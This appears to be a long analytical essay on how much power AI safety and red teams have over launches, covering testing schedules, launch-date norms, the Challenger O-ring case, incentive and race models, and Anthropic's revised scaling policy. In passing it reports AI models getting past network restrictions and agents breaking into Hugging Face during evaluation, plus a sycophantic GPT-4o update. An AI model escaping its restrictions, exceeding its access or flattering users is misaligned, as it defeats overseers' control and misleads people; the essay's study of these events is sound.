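These rights are written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but its scores measure what the companies have promised. None of the three frameworks requires the company to publish how often its leaders rejected a recommendation, so outsiders can't tell how much the advice affects decisions.

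### A flaw on day four

Timing matters a great deal to people who hold these rights, as an invented example shows. A company plans to launch an office assistant in six weeks and reserves the last five working days before launch for safety testing. On the fourth day of testing, two working days before launch, a tester finds that the assistant will hand over a colleague's private files to anyone who claims to be an administrator. Engineers say a proper repair needs three weeks of retraining.

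If the company delays, retraining runs from day 30 to day 44. The testers need another five days to check the new version, so the launch moves to day 50, 19 working days late. Customers and the sales department expect the old date, and the engineers have other work waiting.

The company could add a filter instead. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of attempts and takes three days to build and two to check, which delays the launch by less than a week. But a user can try again with different words. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 15 attempts give about a 79% chance of getting through at least once. The testers also have no time to find out whether the fault appears in other forms.

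The company could instead accept the risk. A manager signs a note saying the fault is unlikely to matter much in practice, and the launch goes ahead on day 31 with a repair planned for later. This option has no downside that week, and if the testers can only advise, the launch manager can choose it alone.

Testers who can set conditions might insist on the filter, and perhaps on keeping the assistant away from the most sensitive files. Testers who can stop the release might get the retraining, but everyone will blame them for the 19-day delay. They can expect to win such an argument occasionally, but a team that causes a delay this long at every launch will probably soon lose its veto.

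Now suppose the same five days of testing happen in week one, on an early version of the assistant. The tester finds the flaw on day 4. Retraining runs from day 5 to day 19 and the second round of tests from day 20 to day 24, which leaves six working days to spare. Nobody has to use a veto, and even a team that can only advise has a fair chance of persuading the manager, who can agree without missing the release date.

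Retraining and retesting together take 20 days, so a flaw of this size causes no delay if someone finds it by the end of week two. After that, each day it goes undetected adds a day to the delay.

Early testing has limits. The company still has to test the version it ships, because the early version may not have the flaw, or later training may introduce a new one. Retraining also takes people and computing power from other work whenever it happens. And a manager who cares only about features can ignore an early finding as easily as a late one, though ignoring the early one is harder to justify.

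### How long testers have had

Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe schedules close to the bad version of this example. The July 2024 *Washington Post* article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the model's launch that May. The newspaper's sources said staff were invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the testing had been sufficient, but that the company was rethinking how it did it.

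*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published by the *Financial Times* in April 2025, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

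Heidecke's answer is reasonable about the quantity of testing. Tests that once took a team several weeks can now run overnight on a computer, and OpenAI's framework of that same month included scalable testing as one way to keep up with faster model updates, as The Decoder noted. Automation does less to speed up repairs. If the company in the invented example could do all its testing in one day, on day 26, it would still launch 12 working days late, because retraining would take as long as before.

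The *Financial Times* also reported a complaint that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the version it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. The complaint partly conflicts with the demand for more testing time, because testing early means testing an unfinished model. Testing an early version is a fault only if nobody checks the final version for differences.

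For 2026 models, the companies have published more about when they made decisions than about how many days their testers had. OpenAI spent more than three weeks, from early August to 1 September, on further evaluations of whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which compares well with the single week for GPT-4o. Those dates don't show how long other tests took or how long outside testers had. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum number of testing days.

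OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that by 18 November OpenAI was asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and acknowledged that this slowed its releases. ITHome also reported that OpenAI had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September. Halting during training lets a company change the model before it has promised anyone a release date. But this halt also suspended evaluation, so testers could not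 use the 11 days to look for other faults in the same models.

### How a central red team hands over its findings

Large companies often have one red team for many products, which makes timing harder to control. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Other groups in the company build the models, applications and features that need red teaming before release. As the number of these products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built software to automate part of the work.

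A central team of this kind does not report to the head of each product it attacks, and it can apply what it learns from one product to the next. But it comes to each system as an outsider, so Bullwinkel and colleagues tell red teamers to start by working out what the system can do and where people will use it. This is easier if the product group shares its plans, but a group in a hurry may not share them.

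The handover depends on the type of fault. In one case the red team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component with a known type of security hole, which could let an attacker reach internal systems. The product group can fix a fault like that quickly with an ordinary software update. Correcting a model that has learned a harmful behavior takes longer, because somebody has to prepare new training data, retrain the model and test it again.

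Microsoft used a "break-fix cycle" for its Phi-3 language models. The red team attacked the model, other staff used the findings to build training data and retrain it, and the red team attacked the new version. They repeated this several times. In such an arrangement, other staff are already waiting for the red team's report because they need it for the next round of work. However, Microsoft's paper is mainly about finding faults and doesn't report how many findings product groups acted on or how often one delayed a launch. The Phi-3 models were also small, so retraining them is far cheaper than retraining a frontier model.

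### Zenko's conditions for being heard

Micah Zenko, an American national security analyst, interviewed more than 200 red teamers and people who had worked with them for *Red Team* (2015). He studied the armed forces, intelligence agencies and private companies, and identified six practices that the successful cases shared.

Zenko's first condition is that the boss must buy in, which means wanting the red team, giving it resources and letting colleagues know that its work matters. He also wants a red team to be outside the group it examines and objective about it, yet familiar enough with the organisation to know how it works and what it can realistically change. Moving the team's reporting line further from that group makes the team more independent but leaves it with somewhat less information about the organisation.

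Two of the practices concern the red teamers, who should be sceptics able to criticise without making enemies and who need a wide enough range of methods that their targets can't predict them. Leaders must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. Zenko's example of failure is the US Federal Aviation Administration's red team, which repeatedly got past airport security in the years before the attacks of September 2001, while officials did little with its findings. The team had access, skill and clear results, but it had no power to make anyone fix the problems it found.

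The last practice is to red-team just enough. Red-teaming too rarely makes the organisation complacent, while doing it constantly demoralises staff and leaves them no time to fix problems. Five days of testing might be plenty for the hypothetical launch, but the plan still falls short because it leaves no time for repairs afterwards.

Zenko's list does not include a right to stop anything. His red teams succeed by persuading a leader who can act on their findings, which suits a general reviewing a plan of attack. At an AI developer, the leader who hears the red team's findings is usually also responsible for the launch and so has a strong reason to resist persuasion.

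## Norms: launch targets, fixing after release and the burden of proof

A safety team can have the right to stop a release and never use it. At a hypothetical company, the head of safety must sign off on every launch. She raises doubts about a model at the launch meeting. One colleague asks which metric has got worse, and another reminds her that the company has already announced the date. An engineer says he can patch the problem next month, and the chief executive asks whether she can show that anyone will come to harm. Nobody overrules her, but she runs out of arguments her colleagues would accept, and she signs.

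Each colleague relied on a norm, an unwritten expectation about how the company works and what counts as a good reason. A norm can be harder to change than a rule because there is no document to revise and no one in charge of it.

### Interviews from 2019 to 2022

The fullest accounts of these norms come from people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, mostly before ChatGPT appeared. These accounts are best read as history because they predate today's frontier models and safety frameworks. Later events have confirmed some of their findings and made others outdated.

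Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd wrote *Owning Ethics* (2019) about "ethics owners", the people a company makes responsible for ethics. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they found three beliefs in technology companies that conflict with this job. Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. Meritocracy here means believing that talented engineers can work out the right answer themselves. Market fundamentalism is the belief that a company should do only what the market rewards. A company that believes in technical fixes will readily postpone a repair, and one that trusts the market will want financial proof before it slows anything down.

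For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most lived in the United States, and their jobs ranged from engineering to law and human resources. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The researchers sorted the answers into common practice, emerging practice found in fewer places, and what people hoped for.

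| | Common in 2019 | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company acts | After pressure from the press or regulators | It reviews some systems before trouble starts | It has a framework for anticipating risks |
| How it measures success | Ill-informed trade-offs against performance | Company-wide ways to evaluate the work | Results include effects on society |
| Who answers for the work | Often nobody, because roles are unclear | Existing departments add some support | Every product process includes it |
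| How it settles conflicts | Individuals use their own judgement | Formal incentives, often too rigid | Goals at every level follow the company's stated values |

The emerging practices were not always improvements. Some companies had moved decisions from individuals to formal processes, but those processes still rewarded things other than responsible AI work, and teams struggled to justify research on responsible AI.

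*Walking the Walk* draws on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people its researchers contacted in 2022. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many people declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may be missing some of the worst experiences. It calls the ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little authority or budget and had to win support for each change themselves. One of them, whom the study calls Dave, asked around to learn whose opinion mattered on a team, then made sure the right people were there when he presented his results. Kate, a doctoral student, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

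Personal influence worked with some teams and failed with others, and a reorganisation could suddenly end it. James, an intern at a large technology company, had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker who has spent a year winning over a product manager may have to start again with a new one, whereas a written right to be consulted doesn't depend on who the manager is. Many product managers may never have met an ethics worker. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team there.

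### Work counts if a metric shows it

Technology companies often give their product teams a main target, known as a North Star metric, such as revenue or monthly users. People's promotions depend on it. The norm in meetings is to ask everyone for a number, which seems fair. But the product team already has its number because the company built systems to collect it, while the safety team may be worried about something rare or something nobody has yet worked out how to count.

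James's job was to look for evidence that the company's platform contributed to real-world harm. His team had to show that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems made it hard to gather. Without that proof, the company continued as before. Rakova and colleagues heard from people who had to express their work in clicks, new users or lost customers. Some thought a misleading metric was a bigger threat than no metric.

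Frontier developers have since set measurable thresholds for some dangers in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra once it thought the model might cross one. But the norm still leads them to sideline concerns that nobody has measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its evaluations and user trials had looked good, and that it had no launch test for this fault. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

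Afterwards the company promised to block a launch if rough measures or testers' judgement pointed to a problem, even when user trials looked good, which is close to the opposite norm. In meetings run this way, people would treat a missing measurement as unfinished work and consider the testers' written opinion alongside the scores. The drawback is that testers disagree, and a manager could use someone's vague misgiving to hold up a colleague's project.

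### The launch date is fixed and safety fits around it

Product teams told Sam, another ethics worker in *Walking the Walk*, that they had no time because they had to get to launch. Nobody on those teams was hostile to her. Leaders set dates to beat investors' expectations, and competition adds to the pressure. Product managers then decide how much time each task gets. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of someone's launch.

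When people in a meeting treat the launch date as fixed, they discuss which tests fit into the remaining days. A safety lead who asks for three tests may leave with one, and her colleagues will feel they have been accommodating. Ethics workers reported better experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage, but teams often came to them after training the model. The researchers suggest this happens because companies keep ethics and product work separate. A product manager who expects trouble from a review may also have a reason to put it off.

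Siva, a director at a large company, was irritated when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product and that each launch already had its own reviews and metrics. Microsoft's central red team found the same problem of scale. Siva also said that good management meant ethical problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias.

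Under the opposite norm, the company would set and announce a launch date only after testing, based on the results, and anyone who wanted an earlier date would have to say which test to drop. A few interviewees worked at companies that had moved in this direction. Product teams there had to assess a product's likely impact at the start, and a committee had to approve any use marked as sensitive in that assessment.

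Press reports of OpenAI's GPT-4o launch party in 2024 suggest that fixed dates remained a problem after these interviews. In 2026, however, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for more testing, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that the company had just cancelled a model over test findings and stopped training its most advanced ones. These decisions show that OpenAI's dates can move, but they came in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which fits Rakova and colleagues' finding that companies act mainly under outside pressure. A launch delayed by safety tests in a year without a scandal would be stronger evidence of change.

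### Whoever wants a delay must prove the danger

Evidence about safety is usually limited, so the launch decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers put a model through 300 realistic tasks and see no serious failure. If the tasks are independent of each other and typical of real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The launch goes ahead if the safety lead has to prove that the model is dangerous, because she has no failures to point to. But the same results would delay the launch if the product manager had to prove that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, since that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

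This norm also burdens the person who objects. Sam said calling loudly for more brakes was risky because the process had no place for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to pull a product just before launch, with no protection if the teams resented it.

Making the objector prove her case has some merit. A useful model helps nobody until it is released, and a company that demanded proof that a system is free of every danger would never release anything, because nobody can prove that. Putting the burden on the person who wants to launch therefore requires a standard that people agree on beforehand, such as the safety case that Google DeepMind requires above certain thresholds. At the meeting, that person would speak first and try to show that the remaining risk meets the standard.

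Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at which 13 small groups discussed how to improve a typical AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to be able to veto a system, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. This would settle who decides, but not how much evidence the veto holder needs to avoid seeming unreasonable to colleagues.

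### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in detail how a safety standard can weaken. Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of them.

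Vaughan found that engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, repeatedly went through the same five steps:

1. They saw a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it.
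4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, which gave them a further reason to accept the same damage next time.

Erosion surprised engineers in 1981, but they came to expect it. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found that hot gas had got past some of the first rings. They suspected that cold had made the rubber less effective, but they accepted this risk too. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people followed the rules for accepting risks, and each acceptance made the next one easier. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

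On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended waiting until the booster joints would be at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked past a joint's sealing ring on a warm day. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. Thiokol usually had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but Robert Lund, its vice-president of engineering, later testified that they had ended up trying to prove that it would not work, and could not. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

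The records contained better evidence than the engineers presented that night. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that heat had damaged the rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. If the rules had put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch, the engineers would have had another day to find it.

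AI developers' standards could slip in the same way without anyone breaking a rule. Gray Swan's attackers, for example, still occasionally succeeded against Astra. If the release causes no disaster, managers may take that as a reason to accept the same failure rate for the next model, even if nobody decided that the rate was safe.

### Problems can wait until after release

Software companies are used to fixing products after release. At a launch meeting, somebody adds a known fault to a list, gives it an owner and schedules the repair for a few weeks after launch. Everyone can accept this because the safety team's finding is recorded and the product team keeps its date. But after the release, the engineers have to fit the repair around their work on the next launch. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees tried to argue for earlier repairs by saying that it was much cheaper to deal with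 a risk before launch than after it had hurt people and the company's reputation.

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases systems in stages, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, attacked the practice in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Despite his close involvement in these formal safety procedures, he thought the culture around them was the main problem.

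Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the former employee's argument that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. He attributed the approach to people whose confidence has made them successful and who assume they can solve problems as they arise. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change of thinking, but found this next to impossible because the company moved so fast.

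Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep an ordinary human mistake from causing disaster. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, a Romanian report on his essay, says he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Mint quotes him proposing two changes. He says AI companies should draw more on other fields' safety expertise, and that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

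The comparison has limits. Tom's Hardware points out that nuclear power and aviation learned many of their lessons from disasters, so their caution comes partly from trial and error. Robinson could reply that AI companies can now borrow those lessons without repeating the accidents. But engineers can calculate fairly well how a pump or a wing will fail, and nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model. Copying a nuclear plant's procedures would not solve that problem, which is presumably why Robinson also asks for new science.

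Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, responded that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said it was also making its research and testing environments more secure, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI's summer and autumn pauses both came after models had got past its controls, so they aren't evidence against Robinson's complaint that the company waits for a failure before it acts.

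The Hugging Face break-in also fits neither side's argument well. It happened during an internal evaluation, so the public release of an unfinished product did not cause it. Longer testing before release would not have prevented it and might have created more opportunities for it. Robinson's call for layers of protection applies to the tests as much as to the launch.

### The case for learning from release

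Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A company that tests it on 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If users then have ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day. Users also do things that testers never think of, and other companies connect the model to tools and data that its developer has never seen. Delaying the release by another month would reveal only some of these problems.

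Supporters of iterative deployment also argue that failures do the least harm when they happen early. If a company releases each model as it improves, people discover faults while the models are still fairly weak, and the company can apply what it learns to the next one. A company that kept its models secret for three years and then released a very powerful one would have to learn everything at once. It would also have been using powerful models internally all that time, with few outsiders able to notice a problem.

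The flattering version of GPT-4o partly supports the argument for fixing problems after release. The fault became obvious within days, OpenAI could return users to the old version, and the company changed its launch process as a result. But some of its testers had already sensed the problem, so OpenAI needed a reason to take them seriously more than it needed millions of users to find the fault.

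Learning from release works best when a company can notice failures quickly and undo them. It can withdraw a chatbot update in an afternoon, but it can't take back stolen passwords or a copy of a model that has spread to other computers. As models gain the ability to act on their own, more of their possible failures can't be undone, which weakens the case for trial and error with the most capable systems. Trial and error remains reasonable for faults such as clumsy refusals or excessive praise. A company could apply both norms by requiring strong evidence before release that it can control irreversible harms, and by monitoring and fixing recoverable faults afterward.

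Organizations also have to draw the right lesson from small failures. NASA recovered the boosters after most shuttle flights and inspected the O-rings, so it had plenty of information from use, but its engineers concluded from the damage that the shuttle could survive it. An AI developer can reduce the risk of a similar mistake by writing down before a release which failures would make it withdraw the model, and by having someone other than the launch manager decide whether they have happened.

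## Do commercial incentives make a peripheral position inevitable?

A company that lets someone other than the launch manager withdraw a model has to accept losing money when that person does so. On a pessimistic view, no commercial developer will accept this for long. The argument has five premises:

1. A prevented accident is invisible. Nobody can point to the break-in that did not happen.
2. The cost of a delay is immediate, and the finance department can measure it.
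3. The people who allocate staff and computing power earn their bonuses and promotions from launches.
4. Much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company.
5. A developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

If all this is true, managers will keep safety staff away from any decision that costs money unless somebody outside the company pressures them. Raising the testers' status or having them report to someone else would change little, because the company would find another way to avoid the expense.

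### The price of a three-week delay

Suppose a repair would delay a launch by w weeks, and the company gains g dollars from each week the product is on sale. The repair lowers the probability of a serious accident by Δp, and an accident would cost the company L dollars. A company that cares only about its expected profit will delay when:

Δp × L > w × g

In an invented example, each week on sale is worth $100 million to a company, and a repair that would delay launch by three weeks lowers the probability of an accident by two percentage points. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone together, including the company, $50 billion. Waiting costs the company 3 × $100 million = $300 million, but the lower risk is worth only 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million to it, so it launches without the repair. The lower risk is worth 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion to everyone together,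 more than three times the cost of waiting. The company would therefore wait at most one week for a repair that is worth a delay of up to ten weeks to society.

The $300 million estimate of society's cost of waiting is a simplification. Customers lose the use of the product, which raises the cost, but some of the company's lost sales go to rivals, which lowers it. Society should still prefer the repair if waiting costs it less than about $333 million a week.

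Nobody in the example is mistaken about the risk. The two answers differ because the company bears only a tenth of the loss. Its choice reverses if any one of these figures moves far enough while the others stay the same:

| Figure | In the example | The company delays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each week on sale | $100 million | Below about $33 million |
| Length of the delay | Three weeks | Under one week |
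| Fall in the probability of an accident | 2 percentage points | Above 6 percentage points |
| The company's own loss | $5 billion | Above $15 billion |

If a repair takes two weeks and each week of delay costs the company $70 million, waiting costs $140 million. If the repair also lowers the chance of an $8 billion accident by two percentage points, it avoids $160 million in expected losses, so the company delays.

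The weekly gain depends heavily on rivals. If customers have no alternative, most will buy three weeks later and the company loses little. If a rival launches in the meantime, customers may sign a year's contract with it.

The blogger thezvi, citing Bloomberg, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.) That revenue is about $1.3 billion a week for the whole company, which yields roughly $140 million a week in operating profit at the 11% adjusted margin in the same post. Delaying one model stops only part of that income, since the older models stay on sale.

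### Estimating what a delay prevents

A company can forecast its weekly sales from past launches, but it has no such records for estimating Δp. Anthropic (2026) described this difficulty for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

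In the invented example, testers might honestly estimate that the repair lowers the risk by as little as half a point or as much as eight points. That reduction is worth $25 million to the company at the low end and $400 million at the high end, so the decision depends on who picks the estimate. If the safety lead has to prove the danger, the low estimate will usually prevail.

Prevented accidents do leave some evidence, such as records of near misses and blocked attacks. Gray Swan's tests, for instance, measured how much harder Astra was to hijack than its predecessor. Such figures show that a safeguard works but not how much harm it averted, so they probably help a safety team keep its budget more than win a three-week delay.

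The manager who decides whether to launch has different financial incentives from the company. Suppose she would lose a $300,000 bonus if a repair delayed the launch until the next quarter, and $5 million in future earnings if there were an accident. If the repair lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, it is worth $100,000 to her, so she launches without it. If the company's own loss from an accident rises to $20 billion, the company should delay, because a $300 million delay would avoid $400 million in expected losses. But the manager's incentives haven't changed, so she may launch against her employer's interest as well as society's. Founders who keep their shares for decades have more reason to worry about a distant accident, although they also gain more from fast growth.

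### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known formal account of competition over AI safety. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

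A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, since who built the AI matters only if the AI works, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is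 at least en, they choose complete safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where skimping on safety speeds a team up. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capability can affect the race as much as skimping on safety (μ = 1). If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (full enmity), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose complete safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

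Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

Nobody can use these formulas to calculate the danger in the actual industry, because nobody has measured μ or e. The race model also has one race and one prize, whereas developers release new systems every few months and share the market. A reader discussing the paper in *AI arms race* objected that a system needs some safety to be effective at all. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts every team equally. The teams in the race model therefore take risks even though they escape none of the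 harm, unlike the company in the delay calculation, which takes risks because it escapes most of it.

Later models change who suffers from a setback. In *To regulate or not* (2019), it hits only the developer that ignored precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and refuse to buy from that developer. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can be used to calculate how likely a private setback must be to deter cutting corners. Two safe developers earn 59 points each, while a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 unless a setback wipes out its winnings. If the probability of a setback is p, cutting corners against a safe rival earns less on average than staying safe when (1 − p) × 121.6 is less than 59, or when p exceeds about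 51.5%. But if both developers are already cutting corners, neither gains by stopping alone until p exceeds about 92.1%. These percentages depend on the game's payoffs, but the gap between them illustrates why developers may find it harder to leave an unsafe race than to avoid starting one.

A danger that threatens all competitors equally may not deter any of them from racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe cancels out when each rival compares moving now with waiting, so both race however large the loss is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and at intermediate levels of danger they may settle into either racing or slowing down together. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down.

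*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a game of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and his co-authors found about information. Ignorance may make teams more cautious when they choose once and cannot respond to each other, but firms that hope to slow down together need to see whether the other is doing so.

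### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprints the clause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the clause.

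Anthropic gave a reason much like the race model, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently doubted that one company could slow down without regulators' help.

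Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy. Its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the protections it had planned for later models were probably more than any single company could achieve. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

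The pledge had also been weaker than it sounded. A footnote to the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people had not understood it that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy committed the company in advance so that it could not give in to later pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Another commenter was astonished that the long debate over the decision had not mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock-market listing.

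Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. This is close to the race model, in which the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will also wait until it has matched them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it at similar cost, but not necessarily a delay. Version 3.0 kept Anthropic's existing protections, including those against chemical and biological weapons, which it had introduced alone in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost.

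The policy rewrite is good evidence that even a developer founded on safety expects to fall behind if it waits alone. It is weaker evidence that commercial incentives drove the change. A company protecting its revenue could have written this policy, but so could one that sincerely wanted to keep doing safety research on the most advanced models, and outsiders cannot tell from the text which motive was behind it.

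Anthropic conceded part of the commercial argument when it said safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It now publishes safety goals partly to make the work harder for staff to neglect. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this kind of pressure relies on the embarrassment of falling short rather than on an ironclad commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one such goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system to match or outdo the outsiders it pays to find ways past its weapons filters. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not involve holding back a model.

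### Who pays for an accident

In the delay calculation, the company takes the risk because it bears so little of the harm. Customers, courts and investors can each make it bear more of the loss.

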